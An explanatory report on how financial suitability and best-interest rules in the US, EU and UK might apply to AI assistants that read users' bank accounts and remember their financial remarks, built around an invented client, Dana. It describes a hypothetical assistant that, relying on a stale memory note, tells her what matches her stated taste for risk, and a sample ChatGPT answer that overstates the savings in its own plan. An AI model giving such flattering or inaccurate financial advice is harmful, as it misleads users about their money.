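# Suitability duties for AI assistants that remember a user's finances

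## How AI assistants come to know and remember a user's finances

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions on any subject, including money. These assistants once had little information about a user beyond what the user typed or uploaded. During 2026 several of the largest AI companies let their assistants read a user's bank, card and investment accounts, and some assistants now also store what the user says about goals and debts for use in later conversations. A human financial adviser with that much information about a client usually owes the client certain duties, the most basic of which is suitability, the requirement that a recommendation fit the client's goals, finances and attitude to risk. Whether an assistant should meet a similar requirement depends in part on what information it holds about a user and how it obtained that information.

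### What the assistants can read

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's finance feature on 15 May 2026 as a preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan, and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT questions about money. OpenAI's current help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, now lists US users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans as eligible.

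A user links a bank account to ChatGPT by signing in to the bank through Plaid, a company whose software connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but not full account numbers. The Finances feature cannot move money, pay bills or trade, although separate third-party apps inside ChatGPT can support trades. Users can also link a credit report from the credit bureau Experian, or run a "Tax Checkup" that estimates what they will owe for 2026. If a user disconnects a bank account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days.

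OpenAI shows how account data change ChatGPT's advice with two sample answers to a request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT suggests cancelling two or three subscriptions and eating out less, which would suit almost anyone. With them, it uses a salary of $110,000 and about $1,620 of dining spending between 1 February and 9 May to propose a dining cap of $450 a month and an automatic transfer of $500 a month to savings. The second answer is far more specific, but it overstates the savings. Spending $1,620 over those 98 days comes to roughly $500 a month, so the dining cap would save about $50 a month, not the $200 given in the plan. The plan also includes a shopping cap that would save about $90, again not the $200 given.

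Account data doesn't show everything that matters about a person's money, so OpenAI added what it calls financial memories. A financial memory is a fact, goal or belief about a user's money that an assistant stores and uses in later conversations. In OpenAI's examples, a user might say that they are saving for a car early next year, that they split the rent with a partner, or that they want to keep a certain sum in their checking account. Users can view and delete these memories from the Finances page.

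Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) describes a narrower service, released on 5 November as a beta for US subscribers to the Pro, Max and Ultra plans. It too connects through Plaid and cannot move or invest money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reports that Claude can read balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions, but not investment holdings. A brokerage account therefore appears as a single figure.

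The treatment of memory differs more sharply. Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank* cites Anthropic as saying that Claude is designed to save nothing to memory from a chat once it has used a person's accounts there. Era has an interest in drawing this contrast because it promotes shared memory as a feature of its competing service. Claude also has a general memory, which Anthropic switches on by default. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a separate setting for topics the company classes as sensitive. Claude saves nothing on these topics until the user turns the setting on, and then shows a notice each time it saves something. Subject to these settings, Claude could still save a remark about money from a chat that doesn't involve the person's accounts.

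Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents Muse as an agent, meaning an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, and says it asks for approval before making a purchase. Plaid's announcement, *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026), reports that Muse launched on 8 September with links to balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information. Meta describes Muse's memory only in broad terms, saying that Muse can act on details a person mentioned once, can make suggestions unprompted, and will "forget" specific things on request.

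All three services are live in the United States, though Claude's is still in beta. Other AI services offer similar features. Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). PYMNTS's *Perplexity Uses Plaid to Personalize Financial Insights* describes read-only links to bank accounts, cards and loans in Perplexity, an AI search service.

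The companies attach disclaimers to these features. OpenAI states that ChatGPT is neither a registered investment adviser nor a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty of care and loyalty to a person whose affairs they handle. Anthropic states that Personal Finance "isn't designed to give investment advice". Yet both invite users to ask personal questions. OpenAI suggests asking, for example, how much cash to keep in checking and how to pay down card debt, and Anthropic suggests asking whether they can afford a trip this spring.

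### An example client

Dana, an invented client, is 60 and newly out of work. She has $225,000 in shares and $15,000 in cash, and she needs $40,000 within a year. Two years ago, while she still had a salary, she told her assistant that she liked high risk and thought her employer's shares were safe. She has since left that employer.

Dana's case depends on the difference between willingness to take risk and capacity for risk, which people often conflate as "risk tolerance". Willingness is how much risk a client says they are prepared to accept, and Dana's recorded willingness is high. Capacity is how much loss the client's finances and time horizon can absorb. Dana's cash covers $15,000 of the $40,000, so she has to sell shares to raise the other $25,000. That is one ninth of her holding at today's prices, but it would be nearly a fifth if the holding first fell by 40%, to $135,000, and she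 has no salary to replace what she sold.

An assistant would learn these facts in different ways. Linked accounts would show the balances and, if the software read them correctly, when her pay stopped. Her age, the $40,000 and her feelings about risk would probably come from conversation. What the assistant could learn would also depend on the product. ChatGPT or Muse could read her holdings and see whether much of the $225,000 is in one company. Claude could not tell this from a balance alone.

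### How a remark becomes part of a later answer

A language model, the program that writes an assistant's replies, does not by itself retain anything between conversations. It works from its training and from the prompt, which consists of the user's question and any text the company's software adds. Memory features work by adding to the prompt. Companies describe their systems only in outline, but the usual design has four stages.

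**Syncing.** Plaid passes account data to the assistant's maker. Bank records are often cryptic, so a Plaid model first works out who received a payment and what kind of payment it was. Robinson (2026), Plaid's chief technology officer, reports in *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance* that the model improved the accuracy of income classification by 48%. OpenAI warns that a spending breakdown may wrongly count transfers, card payments or reimbursements as spending. It also warns that some banks share balances but not holdings or loan details, and that when a connection fails, the Finances page may keep showing data from the last successful sync. If the software classified a severance payment to Dana as salary, the error would hide the most important recent change in her finances.

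During extraction, a model picks out statements from a conversation that look worth keeping. Glennon's guide for Syracuse University, *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, explains that Claude does not save full conversations to memory but extracts relevant details after each chat. Suppose that two years ago Dana typed: "I like taking big risks with my investments, and my company's shares feel like the safe part." A faithful note would record that Dana, then employed, said she liked investment risk and believed her employer's shares were safe. A shorter note might read: "High risk tolerance. Holds employer shares as safe investment." The shorter note presents Dana's belief about the shares almost as a fact. It also uses "risk tolerance" when Dana described only her willingness to take risks, so a person or model reading it later could assume it covers her capacity for risk as well.

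**Storage.** The software saves the note. ChatGPT keeps financial memories as a separate type, while Claude's general memory is, according to Glennon, a running summary. The danger is losing the date and circumstances. One of OpenAI's own examples, "I'm saving up to buy a car early next year," is true when the user types it, but if the software stores those words without a date, "next year" moves forward every January. Dana's "high risk tolerance" note similarly leaves out that she said it at 58, while earning a salary.

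When Dana asks a new question, the software selects stored notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt along with her account data. Suppose she asks how to raise $40,000 by next autumn. Without any notes, a sensible answer would be that $25,000 must come from shares, that share prices can fall a long way in a year, and that she could sell enough now to remove that risk. With the short note in the prompt, the model may begin by mentioning her comfort with risk, suggest spending the cash first and selling shares only as the bills arrive, and recommend keeping her old employer's shares until last as the stable part of her portfolio. Each part of that answer is based on something Dana said, and she might well find it attentive.

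Selection can also go wrong when the assistant uses an accurate note in the wrong conversation. OpenAI says financial memories are specifically for financial conversations, which should keep Dana's views on shares out of a chat about recipes but does less to separate one money question from another. If Dana asks where her 85-year-old mother should keep her savings, the assistant should not draw on a note about Dana's own taste for risk, even though the question is financial.

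Users can delete a memory, tell ChatGPT to remember a correction, or ask which data it used for an answer. They can also open a temporary chat, where ChatGPT doesn't read connected accounts or use memories. But most of these options depend on the user noticing a problem. Account data refresh automatically, so Dana's balances will be roughly current, but OpenAI mentions no expiry date for financial memories. Even disconnecting the Experian credit report leaves them in place until the user deletes them separately. An answer can therefore combine this morning's balance with a two-year-old opinion, and the precision of the balance may make the opinion seem more current than it is.

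### Search engines and robo-advisers

A conventional search engine may use past searches to rank its results, but it returns existing pages, so Dana and a salaried 30-year-old would see the same text in an article on selling shares to cover living costs. A robo-adviser, which is an automated online investment service, is closer to what the assistants now do. It gives each client a fixed questionnaire, typically about age, goals, time horizon and likely reaction to a market fall, then converts the answers into a score and assigns one of a few ready-made portfolios. The method is crude and would probably miss a loan from the client's parents, which ChatGPT can store. But Dana would know when she filled in the form that her answers would decide how the service invested her money. The form would include a question about when she needed the money, even if she wouldn't have thought to mention it.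 The firm would have a dated record of her answers, and an outsider could check the rule that leads from score to portfolio. A general-purpose assistant gathers its information from passing remarks, some made for unrelated reasons, and no fixed rule connects what it has stored to what it recommends.

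## What suitability and best-interest rules require of an adviser

Financial regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all require advisers to base their recommendations on what they know about the client. Suitability is the minimum form of this requirement. A best-interest duty also forbids advisers from putting their own interests ahead of the client's when making a recommendation. A fiduciary duty is broader still because it applies throughout the relationship.

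The duty a client is owed depends on the country, the kind of firm and sometimes the kind of account. A broker and an investment adviser could give Dana the same advice about the same shares, but perhaps only the adviser would have to reconsider her situation the next year. Whether an AI company owes her any of these duties is a separate legal question.

### Brokers in the United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, has the most explicit set of tests. Under FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, a broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that:

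- the investment or strategy suits at least some investors (reasonable-basis suitability). A broker who recommends a product without understanding its risks and rewards breaches the rule, whoever the customer is;
- it suits this particular customer, given the customer's investment profile (customer-specific suitability);
- a series of recommended trades is not excessive for the customer when taken together, even if each would be acceptable alone (quantitative suitability). FINRA sets no single limit, but it may consider how quickly the account turns over, how large the costs are relative to its value, and whether the broker keeps trading in and out.

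The investment profile covers the customer's finances, needs and tax position, what they already own, how old they are and how much investing they have done. It also covers their goals, time horizon and risk tolerance, how soon they will need cash (their liquidity needs), and anything else they tell the broker in connection with the recommendation. A broker must use reasonable diligence to obtain and analyse every item, and can leave one out only after documenting specifically why it is irrelevant to that customer. A broker with too little information must not make the recommendation.

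FINRA doesn't define "recommendation". Under its guidance on the suitability rule, whether a statement counts as one depends on the facts and circumstances. FINRA explicitly includes advice to hold a security, so a broker needs as sound a basis for saying "keep your shares for now" as for saying "buy these". Brokers cannot disclaim their responsibilities under the rule.

For most households, however, Rule 2111 no longer applies directly. Since June 2020 it has excluded any recommendation subject to Regulation Best Interest, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019. Regulation Best Interest covers recommendations about securities, investment strategies and account types made to people who use the recommendations mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Rule 2111 still covers other customers, such as institutions.

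The rule does not define "best interest", as the law firm Armstrong Teasdale points out in *How Should You Care* (2025). A broker complies by meeting the four obligations set out in *Regulation best interest* in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations.

The care obligation closely follows FINRA's three tests and uses the same list of client facts, but it also requires the broker to consider costs as well as risks and rewards, and to have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation doesn't place the broker's interest ahead of the customer's. Suppose two funds both fit Dana and one pays the broker a higher commission. The three tests of Rule 2111 allow the broker to choose that fund for the commission, while Regulation Best Interest requires a reason that concerns Dana.

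The disclosure obligation requires the broker to tell the customer in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, about fees, the limits of the service and any material facts about conflicts of interest. The conflict obligation requires the firm to have written procedures to identify conflicts and either disclose or eliminate them. The firm must also reduce conflicts that give individual brokers an incentive to put themselves or the firm ahead of the customer. It must remove some incentives, including sales contests and bonuses for selling particular securities within a limited period. The compliance obligation requires written procedures for the rest of the rule as well.

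All of this applies "at the time the recommendation is made". If a broker recommended shares to Dana while she had a salary, the broker has no general duty to revisit that advice when the salary stops, unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account. In that case, according to *Regulation Best Interest* by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, the rule also covers implicit recommendations to hold, so saying nothing can count as advice.

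### Investment advisers and retirement accounts

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 governs investment advisers, who typically charge for advice itself and often manage a client's money continuously. The Act doesn't explicitly define their fiduciary duty. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) derives this duty from court decisions and earlier regulatory practice, and divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

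Suitability is one part of the duty of care. The adviser must make a reasonable inquiry into a retail client's financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals. For a comprehensive financial plan, this inquiry would generally cover income, assets, debts, marital status, tax and insurance. The adviser must then reasonably believe that the advice is in the client's best interest. According to the SEC, one consideration is whether the adviser recommends investments only to clients who "can and are willing to tolerate the risks". Dana has said she is willing, but the adviser still has to find out whether she can tolerate them.

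The SEC says an adviser with a continuing relationship will generally need to update a retail client's profile. How often depends on the circumstances, including whether the adviser knows of an event that has made the profile inaccurate. The SEC's examples of events that could trigger a new inquiry are retirement, a change in marital status and a change in tax law. Losing a job at 60 is very close to retirement for this purpose. An adviser who gives one-time advice has no duty to update the profile. The SEC first proposed that advisers "must" update the profile, but softened this in the final version because it thought the obligation should depend on what was reasonable.

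Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Even with that consent, the adviser must still act in the client's best interest. After a trade group for asset managers objected, the SEC also dropped its proposed requirement that advisers put the client's interest "first". Under the final wording, an adviser must not subordinate the client's interest to its own. An adviser can therefore earn a fee and recommend the more expensive of two products if other features justify the cost. An adviser who simply picks the cheapest product without considering the client's portfolio and objectives does not meet the best-interest requirement.

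Client and adviser can agree to narrow the service, for example to a single financial plan, but they can't waive the adviser's fiduciary duty. In the SEC's view, stating in a contract that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary is inconsistent with the Act. The SEC applies the same interpretation to robo-advisers. An adviser may generally rely on what clients report about their own finances, and the SEC would not fault advice based on misleading information from the client.

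The Labor Department also regulates advice on retirement savings. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, people who give paid investment advice on workplace retirement plans can be fiduciaries, and the department's 1975 test determines who counts. Among other conditions, the advice must be regular and must serve as a primary basis for investment decisions, so the test may not cover a single recommendation to move a workplace pension into an individual account. In 2024 the department adopted a much wider definition that would have covered many such one-off recommendations. Two federal courts in Texas suspended the new definition before it took effect, and the department dropped its appeals in November 2025, which left the 1975 test in place. Other rules may still protect a client moving retirement savings, since the SEC treats advice on such transfers as part of an adviser's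 fiduciary duty, and Regulation Best Interest covers brokers' recommendations about accounts.

### The European Union

The EU's main investment law is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). Article 25(2) requires a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio to find out what the client knows about investing and has done before, whether the client's finances could absorb a loss, and what the client wants from the investment, including how much risk they will accept. The firm can then recommend only what suits the client. These requirements separate capacity for risk from willingness to take it more clearly than the American lists do. Capacity is assessed as part of the client's finances and willingness as part of their objectives, so a high level of one can't make up for a low level of the other.

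The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explains how firms should do this in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). National authorities must make every effort to comply with the guidelines and must report whether they do. Much of the text concerns the quality of a firm's information about its client, and ESMA expects considerably more on this point than the SEC does.

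Clients should supply correct information, but the firm must take reasonable steps to check that it is reliable and consistent, "without unduly relying on clients' self-assessment". ESMA wants the firm to ask how large a loss the client would accept over a given period, rather than whether the client feels comfortable with risk. The firm should also ask about income and outstanding loans, rather than whether the client has enough money to invest. When a firm fills in answers from the client's past transactions with it, it should use only objective, relevant and reliable data and let the client correct each answer. It should not make assumptions about a client's experience.

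Firms should also look at the information as a whole and contact the client about any material contradiction. ESMA's examples include a client with little investment experience but an aggressive attitude to risk, and a cautious client with ambitious goals. The contradiction is at least as clear when a client has a high appetite for risk but no salary and a large bill due within the year.

A firm that has an ongoing relationship with a client needs procedures that state which information it will update, how often, and what it will do if the client doesn't reply. A riskier profile is likely to need more frequent updates, and reaching retirement age might trigger one. ESMA also warns against encouraging clients to change their profiles so that an unsuitable product appears suitable. To detect this, it suggests that firms look for profiles that changed repeatedly or only days before a recommendation.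 If new information moves a client into a riskier or more cautious category, the firm should tell them.

Under the guidelines, a firm that offers robo-advice should explain which sources it uses, how and when it will update the client's information, and that the client's answers directly affect what it recommends. It should document and test its algorithms, track changes to them, and be ready to suspend advice if it finds an error likely to make the advice unsuitable. Tools that sort clients into broad categories are not fit for purpose.

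EU legislators have been trying to revise these rules through a package called the Retail Investment Strategy. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament EU Council agreement on retail investment package*, the deal kept the suitability tests but excused advisers from assessing a client's knowledge and experience when offering diversified, simple and low-cost products. It also dropped a separate "best interests" test that the European Commission had proposed. Member states' ambassadors approved the final texts on 5 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Member States' ambassadors to EU approve final compromises on PRIIPs Directive*.

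Parliament then unexpectedly rejected the investor-protection directive on 12 November 2026, by 300 votes to 286, so an adviser's suitability duties remain those in MiFID II. According to *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*, a report by the news agency dpa in the German regional paper Ostfriesen-Zeitung, a Social Democrat complained that the text lacked the ban on commissions that the Commission had proposed, while a conservative complained of new layers of regulation. The member states had yet to vote, and further negotiation remained possible. Parliament did pass separate rules for simpler product information sheets that day. In *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), Renew Europe, the political group of Parliament's lead negotiator, regretted the indefinite delay to rules on social-media influencers who promote investments.

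### The United Kingdom

After the UK left the EU, its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) kept suitability rules derived from MiFID II. A firm that makes a personal recommendation must establish the client's knowledge and experience, ability to bear losses, objectives and risk tolerance, and have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation suits the client.

The Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale, applies alongside those rules and covers much more than advice. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA expects firms to do this when they design, price and explain products, and when they help customers afterwards. The duty doesn't turn every bank or investment platform into a personal adviser, and it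 doesn't make a firm a fiduciary. But a firm that knows its customers are misunderstanding a product can't rely on the small print alone.

Targeted support, a category between general guidance and personal advice, began on 6 April 2026. Full advice is expensive, and British firms had long been wary of telling customers anything specific in case it counted as a personal recommendation. With FCA permission, a firm can now define a group of customers with shared characteristics, design a suggestion that suits the group, and offer it to the group's members. For example, a firm might suggest keeping a year's withdrawals in cash to customers who have recently stopped work, hold nearly all their savings in shares and expect to draw on them soon.

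Dana would match that group, and the suggestion would be sensible for her. The firm would have to check that she belonged to the group, exclude people for whom the suggestion was plainly wrong, and make clear that it had not assessed her full circumstances. It would not have to work out how much she herself needs or what else she owns. Targeted support lets a firm collect less information, but it also limits how personal the suggestion can be. A service that knew Dana's exact balances and built a plan around them would not fit this category well.

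### Who owes what

The duties differ most in how long they last. In the United States, according to the SEC's *Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care*, an investment adviser's fiduciary duty applies to the entire advisory relationship, while a broker's best-interest obligation applies only when the broker makes a recommendation.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | When it starts | Whether it continues after the recommendation |
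|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111 (US) | Brokers, for customers outside Regulation Best Interest | On recommending a security or strategy | Generally no, though a series of trades must be suitable as a whole |
| Regulation Best Interest (US) | Brokers, for household customers | On recommending a security, strategy or account | No, unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account |
| Advisers Act fiduciary duty (US) | Investment advisers | When the advisory relationship begins | Yes, within the agreed scope; one-off advice usually carries no duty to monitor |
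| Labor Department's 1975 test (US) | Paid advisers on retirement plans who meet all its conditions | When the advisory arrangement meets those conditions | Yes, while the arrangement lasts |
| MiFID II suitability (EU) | Firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios | Before the advice or the investment decision | Updating duties apply in continuing relationships |
| FCA suitability rules (UK) | Firms that make personal recommendations or manage investments | Before the recommendation or the investment decision | Mainly where the firm has agreed to a continuing service |
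| Consumer Duty (UK) | Authorised firms serving retail customers | From the design of the product or service | Yes |
| Targeted support (UK) | Firms with FCA permission to offer it | On matching a customer to a group and making a suggestion | No individual review as a rule, but the Consumer Duty still applies |

### Testing a recommendation for Dana

Suppose Dana asks a human broker how to raise $40,000 within a year. The broker considers advising her to keep all $225,000 in shares for now, spend her $15,000 of cash first and sell shares as the bills arrive. This is a recommendation to hold, so the care obligation applies. If the shares are a broad mix, the advice easily passes the reasonable-basis test because holding them might well suit a 35-year-old with a secure salary, but it is harder to establish that the advice suits Dana.

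A 30% fall would cut the value of Dana's shares by $67,500, to $157,500. She would still have to sell $25,000 of them to meet the $40,000 need. That sale would take 16% of the reduced holding, compared with 11% at today's prices, and leave her with $132,500 in shares. The broker can compare this with selling $25,000 of shares now and keeping the proceeds in cash. The figures below show what she would have left in shares, before tax and costs.

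| | Shares rise by 20% | Shares fall by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Sells $25,000 now | $240,000 | $140,000 |
| Sells $25,000 after the change in price | $245,000 | $132,500 |

If Dana waits, she would gain $5,000 in the good case and lose $7,500 in the bad one. Someone with a salary could reasonably take that chance, since the sums are fairly modest. But Dana has no salary to make up the loss, and the bill is due within a year, so she can't wait for prices to recover. Her capacity for risk on that $25,000 is close to zero, regardless of how much she enjoys taking risks.

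Most of the danger is to the $200,000 she doesn't need this year, which would lose $60,000 in the same fall whether or not she had sold early. How much that loss matters depends on what the $40,000 is for. If it is her yearly living cost and she has no other income, then after the first year $200,000 would last her from 61 to 66, ignoring growth, tax and inflation. The $132,500 would run out soon after she turned 64. If instead the $40,000 is a single bill and a good pension starts next spring, she could absorb the fall without much trouble. On the facts so far, her stated willingness to take risk clearly exceeds her capacity on the $25,000, and probably on much of the rest.

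The broker therefore has a good deal to ask before recommending anything:

- What is the $40,000 for, when is it due, and will she need a similar amount the year after?
- Does she expect severance pay, a pension, Social Security or a partner's income, and from what date?
- What debts does she have, and does she own other assets?
- Which accounts hold the shares, and how much tax would a sale create? If she has to pay the tax from the proceeds, selling $25,000 of shares won't raise $25,000.
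- How much of the $225,000 is in her former employer?
- If her shares fell to $157,500 this year, what would she do?

The last question replaces "do you like risk?" with a loss in dollars, as ESMA recommends. Her answer may have changed since she lost her salary. If it hasn't, the broker should still take her high tolerance into account for money she won't need for many years. A recommendation can't exceed either her willingness or her capacity to take risk.

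Dana's belief that her employer's shares are safe needs different treatment, because it is a claim about an investment and not a preference. An adviser has to respect a client's goals, but it also has an independent duty to understand what it recommends, so it can't adopt a client's mistake about a product. ESMA tells firms to assess whether clients understand concentration risk, the danger of depending heavily on one holding. It also asks firms to take particular care over a client's exposure to a single issuer, whose default could cost the client the entire investment. If most of Dana's $225,000 is in one company, she could lose far more than 30%, and the broker should explain why a familiar company isn't necessarily safe.

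Once the broker has the answers, a useful record would contain more than a risk category. It might note that Dana is 60, has no salary, needs $40,000 by a stated date and will accept no loss on that money. It would also give the loss she accepts on the rest and her reasons. Her earlier preference for high risk would stay in the file, marked as superseded, with its date and a note that she was employed at the time. ESMA expects an EU firm's records to show how the firm interpreted the client's information when setting the risk profile, what it changed and why. Someone reading them should be able to reconstruct the reasons for a piece of advice, even if the client never acted on it.

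On these facts, the broker should refuse to recommend leaving the $25,000 in shares or treating the former employer's shares as the safe part of Dana's portfolio. Moving her remaining cash into something riskier would be even worse. Where it applies, FINRA's Rule 2111 specifically prohibits recommending an investment without a reasonable basis for believing the customer can afford the commitment. Under MiFID II, a firm may not recommend a product that does not fit the client's profile. If Dana declined to give the necessary information, ESMA would want the firm to withhold advice rather than guess.

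The adviser could instead recommend selling enough shares now to cover the shortfall and the tax, perhaps starting with the former employer's, but that recommendation would also need justification. A large capital gain might make it better to start with other shares, and an EU firm that proposed moving the proceeds into a new product would have to show that the expected benefits exceed the costs of switching. Dana can still decide to keep everything invested, because suitability rules restrict what the adviser recommends. An American broker can generally carry out an order that the customer chose without a recommendation.

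### What the rules leave out

Rule 2111 and Regulation Best Interest cover securities and strategies that involve them. MiFID II's suitability rules cover financial instruments and structured deposits, which are bank deposits whose return depends on something such as a share index. Much of what people ask about money involves none of these. None of the three requires a suitability assessment for a plan to halve Dana's restaurant spending, or for advice to pay off a credit card before a car loan or to keep six months' expenses in a current account. Other laws cover some of these subjects. In the UK, for instance, firms generally need FCA permission to give individual debt counselling or mortgage advice. Debt advice can also easily come under the securities rules, because "pay off the card by selling your shares" includes a recommendation to sell securities.

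Rule 2111 also excludes much investment education, provided it doesn't recommend a particular security. FINRA lists explanations of diversification and compound returns, historical differences between shares and bonds, the effects of inflation, and estimates of how much income a person will need in retirement. The rule also excludes models for dividing money between types of asset, if they rest on accepted theory and disclose their assumptions. The SEC's fiduciary interpretation doesn't settle how far the Advisers Act applies to impersonal advice, which is advice not presented as meeting a specific person's needs.

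FINRA also excludes the assessment of a customer's investment profile from Rule 2111. Telling Dana that she is a high-risk investor, without reference to any security, would not by itself fall under the rule. The label would be scrutinized only once someone used it to recommend an investment, possibly years after she made the remark it was based on.

For someone in Dana's position, decisions outside these rules can matter more than the choice of investments. If she borrowed $25,000 on a credit card at 22% interest, she could keep all her shares, but she would owe about $5,500 in interest after a year if she repaid nothing. A 30% market fall would lose her $7,500 on the same amount, but that loss is only possible, while the interest is certain. An adviser who proposed the loan so that she could stay invested would probably be recommending an investment strategy, which the rules cover, but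 one who only answered the question "how can I borrow $25,000?" might owe her no suitability duty.

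## Whether those rules apply to a general-purpose assistant

An AI company owes Dana a suitability duty only if its assistant's answers fall inside the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities that need a financial licence and those that do not. Legislators generally define this boundary by activity rather than by a company's main business. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, notes that the British regime covers an activity whether a bank, a technology firm or a dentist carries it out.

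Suppose Dana has linked her accounts and asks what to do with her savings. The assistant might give her:

- an explanation of diversification: spreading money across many companies limits the damage that any one of them can do;
- a stock share: keep $40,000 in cash and hold about half of the other $200,000 in shares;
- a trade: sell these shares in your former employer and buy this fund.

### The United States

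The Investment Advisers Act defines an adviser as a person or company that, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. In a 1987 release, SEC staff explained how they interpret each part of that definition.

The explanation of diversification contains no recommendation about what Dana should buy or sell, so it probably isn't advice about securities, but the trade plainly is. The stock share is harder to classify. According to the staff, specific advice includes telling a client to put set percentages of their money into particular types of fund, but not a general recommendation to divide it between securities, life insurance and tangible assets. "About half in shares" gives a percentage for one class of security, so it looks more like specific advice.

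For the staff, it is enough that a company presents itself as an adviser, charges separately for advice, or gives specific advice more than rarely, even if advice is not its main business. AI companies deny being advisers and charge no separate fee for advice, but people ask assistants about money so often that specific advice can hardly be rare. A company could reply that it sells general-purpose software and that answers about shares are a by-product.

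SEC staff count any economic benefit as compensation, including a fee for a wider service, so a monthly subscription would qualify. It is less clear whether a free plan would. Courts may disagree with the staff, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *SEC v. Amah* (February 2026), a federal appeals court set aside a finding of liability under the Advisers Act because the trial judge had relied on the SEC's reading of "for compensation". Law360's *How 2nd Circ. Gave Loper Bright Real Force In SEC Cases* stresses that the appeals court did not call that reading wrong. The court also noted a lack of precedent on the definition, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition*. A judge would therefore have little guidance in deciding whether a general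 subscription pays for investment advice.

A company that meets the whole definition still falls outside the Act if it publishes a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on this exclusion is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after he was convicted of crimes that included misappropriating a client's money. Lowe kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular shares, and the SEC sued to stop him. Five Supreme Court justices held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion as long as his communications with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal" and did not develop into the person-to-person relationship typical of an adviser and client. Three more justices agreed with the result on free-speech grounds. Justice White wrote for them that the state may license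 someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand".

An assistant composes its answer to Dana once, for her, when she asks, so the answer does not circulate. An answer that draws on her balances and on what she said about risk two years ago is also hard to call impersonal. Even the diversification explanation would start to look personal if the assistant added that most of her money was in one company. In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the SEC's case against an internet stock-picker known as Tokyo Joe. The SEC accused him of giving subscribers individual advice by email and in chat rooms, as well as publishing his picks to all of them.

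AI companies could argue that nobody on their staff knows Dana or exercises judgment for her. That argument is weak, because the SEC already regulates robo-advisers, and since 2002 its registration rule for internet advisers has described software that gives advice based on personal information each client supplies. A better argument, under the First Amendment, is that requiring a licence to answer questions amounts to requiring a licence to speak. The majority in *Lowe* avoided the constitutional question, and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. White's opinion suggests that tailored advice could still be regulated, but he wrote for only three justices.

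The rules for brokers are less likely to apply. A company is unlikely to be a broker if its software cannot trade and it earns nothing when a user buys or sells, so Regulation Best Interest and FINRA's Rule 2111 would not cover it. FINRA reminded its member firms in 2024 that its rules apply whatever technology they use, but it has no authority over an AI company that isn't a member.

The SEC has not settled the question. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Brian Daly, director of the agency's investment management division, acknowledged that it was unresolved whether AI tools could count as investment advice or require registration, and who would be responsible for wrong information. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman how the agency views advice given through AI agents.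 Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concern about "the accountability of AI developers". The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that by October the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance. That may help a registered adviser who wants to use a chatbot, but it leaves open whether the chatbot's maker should have registered.

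### The United Kingdom

Article 53 of Britain's Regulated Activities Order covers advice to an investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. British firms call anything short of this "guidance". The diversification explanation and the stock share are guidance because they name no particular investment, but the trade names two. A milder remark, such as "keep your old employer's shares until last", also concerns a particular investment and could count as advice to hold it.

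Since 2018, a recommendation from most authorised firms has counted as regulated investment advice only if it is personal, meaning that the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances. The Treasury did not extend this narrower test to unauthorised firms, so an unauthorised AI company is subject to the wider one. Under that test, an opinion on the merits of a named share can be advice even if it takes no account of the user's circumstances.

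The company would still have two substantial defences. It could argue that it needs no licence because it does not carry on the business of giving such advice. The order also excludes advice given in periodicals, or through services that consist of regularly updated news or information, if their principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to trade. A general-purpose assistant clearly has other purposes, but it is much less clear that a private conversation is such a news or information service.

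A separate law restricts financial promotions. A business without a licence generally may not invite or induce people to invest unless an authorised firm has approved the message. An answer that urges Dana to buy a named fund might break this rule even if it does not count as advice.

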